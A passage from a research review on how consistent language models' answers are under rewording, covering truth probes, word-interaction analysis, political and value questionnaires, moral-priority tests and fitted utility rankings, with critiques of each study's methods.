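Haller and colleagues next selected the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in their original wording. The AUC was higher on these questions than on the full set, but it declined at a similar rate. With the neural-network probe, the slope was −0.67 for these questions and −0.53 for the full set. With P(True), the slopes were −0.67 and −0.59. There was therefore no sign that the model represented these questions more robustly. They did not check whether the model still answered the altered questions correctly, so the result doesn't show that its answers were brittle too.

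Topic familiarity didn't explain robustness either. Questions on high-school world history had low perplexity (8.5) and a steep slope (−2.04), while those on sociology had higher perplexity (16.0) and a much gentler slope (−0.57). Both topics started with an AUC of about 0.8. Haller and colleagues infer that training on more, and more varied, examples may do little to improve robustness.

The data are not enough to support that inference. The history questions averaged 238 words or tokens and the sociology questions 22. A long passage makes its later words easier to predict, so it can have low perplexity even if the facts in it are rare. Perplexity also doesn't measure how many ways the training text stated a fact, which made the difference in the experiments with invented biographies. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* used another kind of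 test and reached a different conclusion, that greater familiarity went with more stable judgements when the framing changed.

#### What a falling probe score means

Haller and colleagues altered text in ways few users would, such as inserting a comma every five characters or imitating Yoda's speech. They chose these changes to make the text unfamiliar, and avoided free paraphrases because it is hard to generate ones that are unusual but keep the original meaning. A drop in score on their altered text is therefore weak evidence about ordinary rewording.

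*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) used natural paraphrases to test models fine-tuned on wrong answers. A linear probe found an "honesty" direction with an AUC of at least 0.9997 on the original TruthfulQA questions. The AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases made by replacing words, restructuring sentences or translating them into another language and back. The probe was not retrained on the paraphrases, so the drop shows that the probe depended on wording, but the models may have kept the information in another form.

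Milder rewording hurts probe performance less. Probes in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) still had an AUC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions, but the rewording only added phrases such as "Simply put" before the answer.

It is also uncertain whether these probes detect truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* tested a probe on the last token in Llama-3-8B. The probe distinguished correct answers from errors that had no basis in a learned association with an AUC of 0.93. For errors based on a real association, such as giving Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, the AUC was only 0.69. The probe seems to detect mainly whether the model is recalling something about the subject. A typo in a name could disrupt that recall and lower the probe's score, even if the model would recall the fact from a prompt without the typo.

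A probe can also miss information that the model uses. The probes in Haller and colleagues' study used only the activations at a statement's final token. Changing the word order puts a different word there, and the relevant information may remain at an earlier token. A decline in AUC shows that the information became harder to extract from the final token, while P(True) measures what the model can do with all the information available to it.

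### Combinations of words

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for hidden instability without training a probe. They hid different combinations of words in a question and recorded how the score of the correct answer changed. From these scores they calculated interactions, which are the effects that words have only in combination. For two words:

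interaction = score with both − score with the first only − score with the second only + score with neither

Qin and colleagues give the example of "green hand", which means a beginner. Suppose, using invented scores, that the score is 0 with neither word, 0.1 with "green" alone, 0.2 with "hand" alone and 1.5 with both. The interaction is 1.2, the score with both words minus the scores for each word alone.

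In one example, a model had to choose which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched its choice from dogs to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs", which reflects the general topic, hardly changed (0.62 to 0.61). But the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs", the combination that makes dogs the right answer, fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

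Interactions also changed when the answer stayed the same. Qin and colleagues called an interaction unstable if it changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. In their case studies, 60–80% of the important interactions were unstable even though the model gave the same answer under both templates. This can happen because the answer depends on the total, and contributions of 0.5 and 0.3 add up to the same score as 0.9 and −0.1.

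These percentages may overstate how much the model's processing changed. The formula can split any function into interactions that add up exactly to its output, so the exact match doesn't prove that the model uses these interactions internally. Qin and colleagues' finding that the largest 3–5% of interactions closely reproduce the output is better evidence. But they counted an interaction as important if it was large under either template, which favours interactions that happened to be unusually large under one of them.

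Calculation error may also partly explain why interactions among many words were the least stable in every comparison. An interaction among ten words combines 1,024 scores, so small changes in those scores can add up to a large change in the result.

To compare 50 open models, Qin and colleagues calculated the average relative change in an interaction, where *a* and *b* are its values under two templates:

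relative change = |*a* − *b*| ÷ ((|*a*| + |*b*|) ÷ 2)

The score ranges from 0, for no change, to 2, for a change of sign. Average scores ran from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even 1.27 is high, since it corresponds to a more than fourfold difference between the two values. Models with lower scores tended to give more consistent answers.

Larger models had more stable interactions than smaller ones in the same family, which agrees with the P(True) results but not with Haller and colleagues' probe results for Llama 70B. Fine-tuning on instructions and adding one worked example to the prompt also made interactions more stable. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, were less stable than models that use all their parameters every time. Qin and colleagues suggest that changing the template may send the same question through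 different parts, but they did not trace the routes to check. Size, fine-tuning and worked examples mostly stabilized interactions among a few words, while interactions among many words remained almost as unstable.

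## Political and value questionnaires

Questions about politics and values have no answer key, so researchers can check only whether a model gives the same answer each time. Many studies still give models questionnaires written for people, and use the answers to place a model on a political map or compare it with a country's citizens. Changes in wording or format can move a model far on such a map, though often not out of its quadrant. In the most direct comparison so far, models were somewhat less consistent on opinion questions than on factual ones.

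### How a model takes a questionnaire

The Political Compass Test is an online quiz with 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives a position on an economic axis (left to right) and a social one (libertarian to authoritarian). To test a model, researchers usually put each proposition in a separate prompt, ask for the model's opinion, list the four options and tell it to pick one.

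In the World Values Survey, interviewers question people in dozens of countries about subjects such as family, religion and politics, and record most answers as numbers on a scale. Some of the questions make little sense for a model. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) leaves out those about income, health and personal experience, and changes "your life" to "human life" in some of the remaining 143. These edits make refusals less likely, but the people whose answers are compared with the model's answered the original questions.

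A third source is the voting advice application, a website that matches voters with parties by asking both about the same policies. Researchers can compare a model's answers with those of real parties, without relying on a quiz designer's view of which answers are left-wing.

### Forced choices and paraphrases in 2024

By February 2024, twelve studies had given the Political Compass Test to language models, and ten had instructed the models to pick one of the four options. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) left that instruction out in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. None of their ten models chose an option for more than 76% of the propositions, and three of the four GPT models never chose one. The researchers read 100 of the replies in which a model didn't choose. The model stressed that it could not express an opinion in 95 of them and argued both sides in 63.

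Röttger and colleagues then added increasingly forceful instructions, ending with "or I will lose my job and my grandmother will die". GPT-3.5 chose an option for at least 81% of propositions under each of these instructions, while GPT-4 almost never did. Llama 2 complied with plain instructions but stopped when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. A forced-choice test therefore shows which side a model picks when it isn't allowed to stay neutral, as many of these models otherwise would have.

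The wording of the opening question also mattered. Röttger and colleagues tested ten versions on Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, the models that complied most often. When they asked for Mistral's "perspective", it scored −3.6 on the economic axis and −5.2 on the social one. When they asked how it "perceives" the propositions, it scored −6.0 and −3.5. The distance between the two positions is:

√((−6.0 + 3.6)² + (−3.5 + 5.2)²) ≈ 2.9

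GPT-3.5 moved by about 3.0. Both distances are larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own map for the 2020 election, but both models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant under all ten wordings.

Rewording also changed many individual answers. Mistral agreed with 14 of the 62 propositions under some wordings and disagreed with them under others, and GPT-3.5 did so with 23. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view".

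Röttger and colleagues also asked for free text, such as a blog post that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in multiple-choice form but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. No proposition changed in the opposite direction. Random instability would have produced changes in both directions, so the format must have pushed the answers towards agreement in multiple choice or towards disagreement in free text.

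Asking a model to describe its own politics can give a different result from asking it to respond to political propositions. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models rated themselves as centrist, but their answers to the propositions put them in the libertarian-left quadrant.

#### More paraphrases, and statements from real elections

In *Yes, no, maybe?*, Haller, Vamvas and Jäger (2024) used 500 paraphrases of each Political Compass statement and found that even the most stable models reversed their answers under some of them. If 2% of paraphrases reverse an answer, a random set of ten has an 82% chance of missing them all (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82), while a set of 500 will almost certainly include several. Stability also varied widely between statements within one model, so a single score for the whole test is weak evidence about any one opinion. Models tended to agree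 more with statements that expressed positive sentiment, so a more cheerful word in a paraphrase could change the answer.

Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, gave six models 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries. Each statement was presented under six instructions, some personal ("Do you agree or disagree?") and some impersonal (classify the statement as "favorable" or "detrimental"). GPT-3.5's answers fell on the same side under all six instructions for 83% of statements, Llama 2 70B's for 75% and Llama 2 7B's for 36%.

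Ceron and colleagues then kept only the statements on which a model's stance also stayed the same under paraphrase, negation, reordering of the labels and repeated sampling. On these statements, the models' answers agreed with left-wing parties more often than with right-wing ones. But the larger models' answers also supported law-and-order policies, and the models' answers generally showed no clear stance on restricting migration. A model could therefore answer consistently on many individual policies without matching any party's programme.

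Later studies mostly agree that small models are less stable and that a model's broad positions change less than its individual answers. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) asked models to vote on parliamentary motions and reworded the request. The smaller models sometimes changed their votes, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini rarely did. Each model's overall pattern of agreement with the parties stayed the same. Researchers have also begun to vary the question format within the test. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), for example, presents each Political Compass proposition twice, once with the "agree" options first and once with the "disagree" options first, and averages the results.

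### Facts and opinions under the same changes

Kamal and colleagues tested facts and opinions in the same way, which none of these studies did, so their results can show whether opinions are less stable than facts. They gave models from four families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) three sets of factual questions: MMLU, ARC, and CulturalBench, which tests knowledge of different cultures. The three sets of opinion questions were the Political Compass Test, the World Values Survey, and ValueBench, a collection of items about values. The models had to choose one labelled option for each question. The table gives the average majority share for each of the seven perturbations.

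| What changed | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single words replaced by near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Instruction in a logically equivalent form | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Format | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Average of all seven | 0.849 | 0.787 |

Consistency was lower for opinions in every row, but the gap ranged from half a percentage point for near-synonyms to almost 16 points for option order.

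#### A problem with the option-order scores

The score of 0.485 for factual questions looks too low. Suppose Kamal and colleagues compared answers by content, so that "Paris" counts as the same answer whether it is option A or option D. The most common answer to a question must then come up at least as often as the correct one:

majority share ≥ share of orders answered correctly

Average accuracy could therefore be at most 48.5%, which would be poor for recent models on these tests. Gemma-2, for instance, answered about 90% of ARC's harder questions correctly in the study by Hua and colleagues.

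Comparing answers by letter would explain the low score. If the correct option is A, D, B and C in four successive versions of a question, a model that always picks it gives four different letters and scores 0.25, while a model that ignores the content and always answers A scores 1. If answers were compared this way, a low score could indicate robustness, and the lower score for opinions could even mean that models followed the content more closely on those questions.

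Kamal and colleagues describe converting substituted labels back to the original letters, and they kept track of the correct option when they reordered a factual question, but they do not say which method they used to compare answers across option orders. The option-order row is therefore not evidence that opinions are more fragile than facts. The same problem affects the paper's significance tests, which include the option-order results.

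Without that row, the averages are 0.910 for facts and 0.863 for opinions, so the gap shrinks from 6.2 points to 4.6. The paraphrase result is the safest basis for a conclusion. On average, 6.2% of paraphrases of factual questions drew an answer other than the most common one, compared with 11.2% for opinion questions.

Kamal and colleagues paraphrased only the instruction, not the question or proposition, so their comparison may understate the effect of rewording an opinion item itself. They also name the model families but not the versions or sizes.

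Opinion scales may exaggerate the difference. A move from "agree" to "strongly agree" lowers the majority share as much as a move from "agree" to "strongly disagree", and most factual questions have no neighbouring answers of this kind. In *The Generation Gap* (2024), 56.3% of World Values Survey questions drew different answers across eight prompts, but for 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on the most common option or one next to it. So part of the five-point gap for paraphrase may come from models changing how strongly they agree rather than which side they take.

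#### Better evidence on option order

Other studies did compare reordered answers by content, and found large effects on opinion questions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for half of its samples and converted the replies back to the original scale. The average answer still moved by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale, towards whichever options came last. With four options, that is more than half the distance from one option to the next.

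Models can also favour a label regardless of which answer it marks. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that models strongly preferred the letter "A" even when the answers were randomly assigned to letters. When the researchers averaged over all possible orders, the answers of models without chat training were close to an even split. Most of the apparent opinion in those models came from the labels and their order.

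Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, tested whether a different way of reading the answer would help. They compared the probability of the option's letter, the perplexity of the complete answer (such as "A. Strongly agree"), and the text the model wrote. For the second method, they turned perplexity into a probability:

probability of an option = (1 ÷ its perplexity) ÷ (sum of 1 ÷ perplexity over all options)

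On 206 World Values Survey questions, complete answers tended to be the most stable, but the results of all three methods changed with the prompt style, option order or labels. Written answers were not consistently more stable than letter probabilities across prompt styles. Better scoring had removed much of the apparent brittleness on factual benchmarks, but not on these questions. Larger models were more stable under every method.

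### Direct and step-by-step answers

A survey prompt may ask for a number alone or for a justification first. Libovický compared the two in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with greedy decoding and with sampling. After rescaling all answers to run from 0 to 1, the study measured how far each model was from the human average:

mean squared difference = average over questions of (model's answer − average human answer)²

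The table compares the models' answers in English with those of people in the United States. Lower figures mean a closer match.

| Model | Sampled, number only | Sampled, justification first | Greedy, number only | Greedy, justification first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.073 | 0.059 | 0.098 | 0.088 |
| Mistral | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.094 | 0.188 |
| EuroLLM | 0.059 | 0.125 | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.074 | 0.062 | 0.082 | 0.199 |

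Among the six countries in the study, the difference ranged from 0.009 (the United States and the United Kingdom) to 0.069 (Germany and Iran). With sampling and a justification, Mistral was about as close to Americans as some other Western populations are. With greedy decoding and a justification, it was almost three times as far from Americans as Germans are from Iranians.

Asking for a justification brought three of the four models closer to the American average when they sampled their answers, but only two when they used greedy decoding. Libovický recommends asking for justifications and taking at least 100 samples, partly because this is closer to how people use chatbots. That is a reasonable argument for realism, but the study did not reword the questions, so it does not show whether justified answers are more robust to rewording, even when they closely match a population's answers.

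### Tracing a change of stance

Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, changed one feature of the wording at a time in the statements that Ceron and colleagues had collected. One statement was that organisers of events should be able to request a vaccination certificate. Four kinds of rewrite kept the meaning:

- switching between active and passive
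- beginning with "It is", as in "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers of events should be able to request"
- beginning with "What", as in "What the organizers of events should be able to request is"
- replacing a verb with a longer phrase, such as "make a request for" instead of "request"

Two other kinds reversed the meaning, either by adding "not" or by using an opposite word such as "unable". Each model rated each version 30 times on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Huang and colleagues counted a stance as clear only if the 95% confidence interval for the average rating lay outside a narrow neutral band. They counted a flip if the model took a clear stance on both versions but the two stances were inconsistent, for example if it agreed with both a statement and its negation.

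| Model | Ratings with a clear stance | Flip rate, lowest to highest across the six rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | Almost all | 3.5–27.0% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | Slightly more than half | 0–19.0% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 54–68% | 0–23.0% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 40–56% | 0–14.3% |

Replacing "request" with "make a request for" had almost no effect, while negations and opposites caused the most flips. The larger models flipped less often, but they also took a clear stance less often. The flip rate excludes every pair with an unclear stance, so their lower rate may come partly from giving more neutral ratings.

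Huang and colleagues also separated the variation in the ratings into three sources: the policy, the rewrite and repeated sampling. They converted each variance into a typical difference between two ratings:

typical difference = √(2 × variance)

For the smaller Gemma model, rewrites that kept the meaning shifted the rating by 0.6 to 1.2 points, depending on the kind of rewrite. Repeated sampling shifted it by 0.2 to 0.4 points, and switching to a different policy shifted it by 2.1 to 2.3. Changing only the grammar therefore had roughly a quarter to a half of the effect of changing the policy. Some of the shift from grammar may be reasonable, because "It is the vaccination certificate that..." can suggest a contrast with some other document.

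#### Replacing activations

To find where these shifts arise, Huang and colleagues replaced activations much as Liu and Chu had done. They copied those at the last token of the original prompt into a run on the rewritten statement, one layer at a time. They then measured how much of the original spread of ratings came back:

restoration = 1 − (distance from the original ratings after the replacement ÷ distance before it)

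Replacing the whole output of a middle-to-late layer restored the ratings best. Replacing the output of only one of the layer's two main components was much less effective. The pattern was similar for all the rewrites, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that different grammatical changes affect the rating through largely the same later steps.

Replacement was guaranteed to work in the last layers, because the model computes its next token directly from those activations. The weaker effect in early layers is more informative. It suggests the model had not yet moved the relevant information to the last token. Huang and colleagues accept that the method shows where a replacement is enough to restore the answer, but not where the sensitivity to wording begins.

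For negations and opposites, they traced only the cases in which the model had correctly reversed its stance. They traced no other kinds of rewrite in the two larger models, so the results for those models describe how a correct reversal reaches the answer and can't explain the mistaken flips.

### Comparison with human respondents

People's survey answers also depend on wording. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge this but call the instability of models "much more extreme". However, they did not give their reworded test to people.

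Ceron and colleagues compared models directly with people, though on a small scale. Six students answered 50 of the statements, along with a paraphrase, a negation and an opposite of each. Agreement between answers to a statement and its paraphrase, measured by kappa, was 0.90 for the students, 0.89 for Llama 2 70B and 0.52 to 0.66 for the other five models. On paraphrases, one model from 2023 was therefore about as consistent as the students. The students saw all 200 items in one questionnaire, so they may have recognised some repeated statements and kept their answers consistent, whereas the models received each item separately.

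People did much better on negations. Kappa should be negative here, because a consistent respondent changes sides. It was −0.69 for the students and between −0.10 and −0.36 for the models. But even perfect reversal gives −1 only if the respondent agrees with half of the original statements. Someone who agrees with a share *a* of them and reverses every answer has a kappa of:

kappa = −2*a*(1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − 2*a*(1 − *a*))

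With *a* at 80%, this is −0.47. Most of the models tended to agree with the statements, which may explain some of their shortfall. It cannot explain all of it, because the two smallest models did no better than random answers on the negation and opposite tests.

Models resemble people less in how they respond to the order and labels of the options. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* notes that order effects in human surveys are usually modest, unlike the shift of 0.20 it measured in models. People may favour the first options on a list, but the models preferred the letter "A" wherever it appeared. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models for wording effects known from survey research. The models generally failed to reproduce these effects, especially the models trained on human ratings of their replies. A correction developed for human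 surveys may therefore not work on a model.

Survey experiments usually give each wording to a different group of people and compare the groups' averages, whereas most tests of models count how often one model changes its answer. A modest shift in a human average could hide many individual changes, just as stable benchmark scores hide changes in a model's individual answers.

A model's average answers can also match people's without being linked to one another in the same way. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also tend to hold particular views on family life. Libovický compared such links across the whole survey. The Mistral setting that best matched Americans' average answers scored 1.62 for the difference in these links, while differences between countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. The model's answers were more strongly linked to one another than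 those of real respondents.

### Why opinions may be less constrained

Training text usually supports one answer to a well-known factual question. Almost every document that names the capital of France names Paris. But the same text includes many writers who think the rich pay too much tax and many who disagree. A model trained on it may give "agree" and "disagree" similar probabilities on that question, so rewording the question can easily reverse its answer.

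Later training can weaken the constraint further by teaching a model to stay neutral on controversial subjects. A forced-choice prompt rules out the neutral reply, which may have been by far the model's most probable answer. The result then depends on which of several unlikely options is most probable. The same thing happens when scoring software compares only the letters A to D.

Kamal and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that when a question has no correct answer, a model may treat the wording, labels or order of the options as hints about how it should respond. They cannot distinguish between these explanations because they recorded which option each model chose but not the probabilities of the other options.

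The difference is unlikely to apply to every fact and every opinion. Röttger and colleagues found propositions on which a model gave the same answer under every prompt, while a model asked where a little-known painter died can name a different city each time. Training text may constrain a model's answer more tightly on a view that nearly all writers share than on an obscure fact. Researchers could match factual and opinion questions by how much more probable the model's first choice is than its second, and then reword both. If the gap in consistency disappeared, the small difference in probability between answers would be enough to explain it. If the gap remained, models would be responding to wording in some way specific to opinions.

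## Choices and preferences that stay stable

Some answers that involve values survive rewording. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, asked models whether to deal first with a person or animal in little danger or with an object about to be damaged. Rewording the questions did not reliably change how often four models put the living being first. Other studies have found that models' choices between many outcomes largely fit a single ranking, but such a ranking can still depend on how the researcher asks.

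### ProtectionBench

ProtectionBench, a test by Li and colleagues, has 285 prompts based on 34 physical situations. In one, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of clean water when an e-book reader falls in. The model can first lead the dog out or pick up the e-book reader, and whichever it leaves will stay in the water for another minute.

With little or no thinking, the nine models ranged from putting the living being first in 7% of responses (Claude Sonnet 5) to 79% (Jev 1.13, which outputs decisions instead of text). Four human raters always chose the object. Their agreement is less surprising because the researchers had screened the situations partly by asking reviewers whether they would deal with the object first.

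To test rewording, Li and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite each prompt once. Each rewrite had to keep the facts, the numbers and the order of the two actions, and could not add dangers or moral rules. Two other models then checked that each rewrite kept the meaning and constraints, read naturally and differed substantially in wording. The researchers kept only the rewrites that passed every check by both models, which left 262 prompts covering all 34 situations. They read 50 of these rewrites and found no changes of meaning.

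Four models answered each version four times. The table shows how often they put the living being first.

| Model | Original | Reworded | Change in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 | −6.3 to +0.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 | −4.8 to +9.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 | −5.6 to +3.8 |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 | −22.3 to +9.8 |

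All four intervals include zero, but they don't rule out a real shift. Jev's interval runs from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 10. DeepSeek's only just includes zero, and a fall of 6.3 points would be more than two-fifths of its original rate. For the three chat models, different judges labelled the answers to the original and reworded prompts, which could hide or create a small shift.

The comparison covers overall rates. Individual choices were less stable, even without rewording. When DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi answered each original prompt four times, each model gave both answers at least once on 35–38% of the prompts. Their tendency across many situations was stable, but a user who asks about one dog could still get either answer.

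Models that ignored the facts could also produce a stable rate, so Li and colleagues included ten prompts in which the living being faced the greater danger, such as a cat falling from a high balcony while a cup falls towards a padded box. The three chat models put the living being first in 95–100% of these responses, compared with 14–18% in the main test. Their choices therefore depended much more on the facts than on the wording, which had little or no effect that the test could detect.

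### Controversial and uncontroversial topics

An older study, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), covered a much wider range of subjects. It tested models including Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o on about 180 topics, some controversial, such as euthanasia, and others not, such as national parks. GPT-4 wrote the questions, their paraphrases, and translations between English and Chinese, German or Japanese, about 8,000 items in all.

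Moore and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to supporting and opposing something under each version of a question. They calculated the central set of probabilities and then:

inconsistency = average distance between each version's probabilities and the central ones

The score is 0 if the probabilities never change and about 0.46 if the model switches completely between support and opposition.

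The larger models, with at least 34 billion parameters, were fairly consistent across paraphrases, translations and related questions on a topic. They were at least as consistent as people across paraphrases and related questions. Llama 3 had an average inconsistency of 0.19 on related questions, compared with 0.29 for 84 human participants.

This comparison favours the models, because each human answer counted as complete support or complete opposition. A person who changes sides between two questions gets the maximum score, whereas a model that moves from 55% to 45% support scores close to zero, even though its most probable answer has also changed.

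Models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones. On related questions, Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent, while GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent. Some of this difference may come from how GPT-4 wrote the questions. "Yes" meant support in 91–98% of the uncontroversial questions, but in only about 65% of the controversial ones about the United States. A model that always said yes would therefore look more consistent on the uncontroversial topics. A tendency to say yes cannot explain why paraphrases showed the same pattern, since rewording a question doesn't change which answer means support.

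### Coherent choices

Choices are coherent if they fit a single ranking. Suppose a model chooses between a kayak, a horse and a parrot, two at a time. If it picks the kayak over the horse and the horse over the parrot, it should also pick the kayak over the parrot. If it picks the parrot instead, the choices form a cycle and no ranking fits them. Two of the eight possible combinations of choices are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

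Coherence is a different property from robustness to wording, and a model can have either one without the other:

| Model | Choices under wording 1 | Choices under wording 2 | Coherent? | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Kayak over horse, horse over parrot, kayak over parrot | The same | Yes | Yes |
| B | Kayak over horse, horse over parrot, kayak over parrot | All three reversed | Yes | No |
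| C | Kayak over horse, horse over parrot, parrot over kayak | The same | No | Yes |

Model B ranks the options consistently under each wording, but the second ranking reverses the first. A researcher who averaged its choices over both wordings would conclude that it was indifferent among the three options. Model C never changes a choice, but its choices form a cycle.

Some definitions of a stable preference, such as the one in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), require both that the choices be consistent with one another and that an option have the same utility whatever its label.

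### Fitting a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested how coherently 23 models chose among 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. Each prompt described two outcomes, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. The researchers usually ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1, and they combined the results from both orders of the options.

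Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs. To avoid testing them all, an algorithm repeatedly selected pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value and had appeared in few comparisons.

Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how strongly the model favours it. In their version, called a Thurstonian model, each outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean *μ* with variance *σ*²:

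probability of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ((*μ(x)* − *μ(y)*) ÷ √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)))

The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the difference into a probability. If the means are equal, the probability is 50%. If *x* has a mean 1 higher than *y* and both variances are 0.5, the probability is 84%. The researchers fit the means and variances to the model's choices, then check how well the result predicts choices left out of the fit.

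The predictions were more accurate for more capable models, which also chose more decisively and produced fewer cycles. The largest models had a cycle rate below 1%. When answering in their own words, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues checked robustness in only two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They changed the language, spelling, punctuation, question phrasing and option labels, and also placed the question after long software records. They report strong correlations between the utilities from different versions. However, the outcomes vary so much in value that the correlation could stay high even if many choices between outcomes of similar value changed, as long as the model kept ranking outcomes like an asteroid strike far below outcomes like a kayak.

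### Forced choices and a neutral option

The most disputed result in *Utility Engineering* concerned the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to each country:

utility of saving *N* lives = *a* × ln *N* + *b*

They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. By this measure, about ten lives in the United States had the same utility for GPT-4o as one in Japan. The calculation can turn small differences in utility into large exchange rates. If two countries have the same *a*, the rate is e raised to the difference in *b* divided by *a*. When *a* is 0.2, a difference of 0.46 in *b* gives a rate of 10 to 1.

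In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on two rating scales. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that had it as the midpoint.

Both studies can be right, because GPT-4o may lean slightly towards some countries when it has to choose but select the neutral answer when it can. Adding a neutral option changes the question and not just its wording, so the result doesn't show that the forced choices are brittle. But it does make the ten-to-one exchange rate poor evidence of what GPT-4o would choose outside a forced choice.

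Khan and colleagues also put 180 survey questions to five models with changes that should not have affected the answers. They reversed the order of the answer scale, and asked for either a number or the words of the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data (0.114).

In another test, the models compared job application letters written to express opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results for three of the six pairs of values. Khan and colleagues conclude that stability does not hold in general, but accept that it may in particular cases.

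### Later tests of preferences

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model saw two questions, picked one and then answered it. More capable models produced fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67). After the researchers removed six models that strongly favoured the first or second position, the correlation was −0.60, but the rank correlation was no longer significant. In a similar experiment with professional tasks, the same kind of filtering removed most of the trend. Some of the apparent link between capability and coherence may therefore come from weaker models choosing by position.

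Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the utility fitting on seven newer models. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit. The researchers then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their writing won a competition. Judges preferred writing done for a high-ranked outcome to writing done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, close to chance (95% interval 48.7–53.6%). A direct appeal to try hard raised the corresponding figure to 76.8%. The models could write better when prompted to, but the rankings found in their choices did not affect the quality of their writing.

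#### Cycles under one wording

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found incoherence that rewording cannot explain. They tested seven open models on moral dilemmas, jokes, city populations and the half-lives of atoms, using four wordings and both option orders. Even within a single wording and order, the choices broke a condition that should hold if they come from one ranking with simple random noise. If a model usually chooses A over B and B over C, then:

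probability of A over C ≥ the larger of (probability of A over B) and (probability of B over C)

A set of choices can break this condition without forming a cycle. The utility model that Mazeika and colleagues used in *Utility Engineering* can also break it, because it gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose outcome A has a mean utility of 1 and a variance of 9, while B has a mean of 0.9, C has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.01. The model then chooses A over B 51% of the time and B over C almost always, but A over C only 63% of the time. Failing the test is therefore stronger evidence against simpler utility models than against this one.

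Some choices also formed cycles. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several internally coherent rankings. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. For Gemma 4 31B, one ranking was enough to describe its choices in the moral dilemmas, where the model protected children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals. Describing the same model's choices between jokes took the equivalent of about three rankings. Some models' answers about city populations also required several rankings, so this incoherence is not limited to questions of value.

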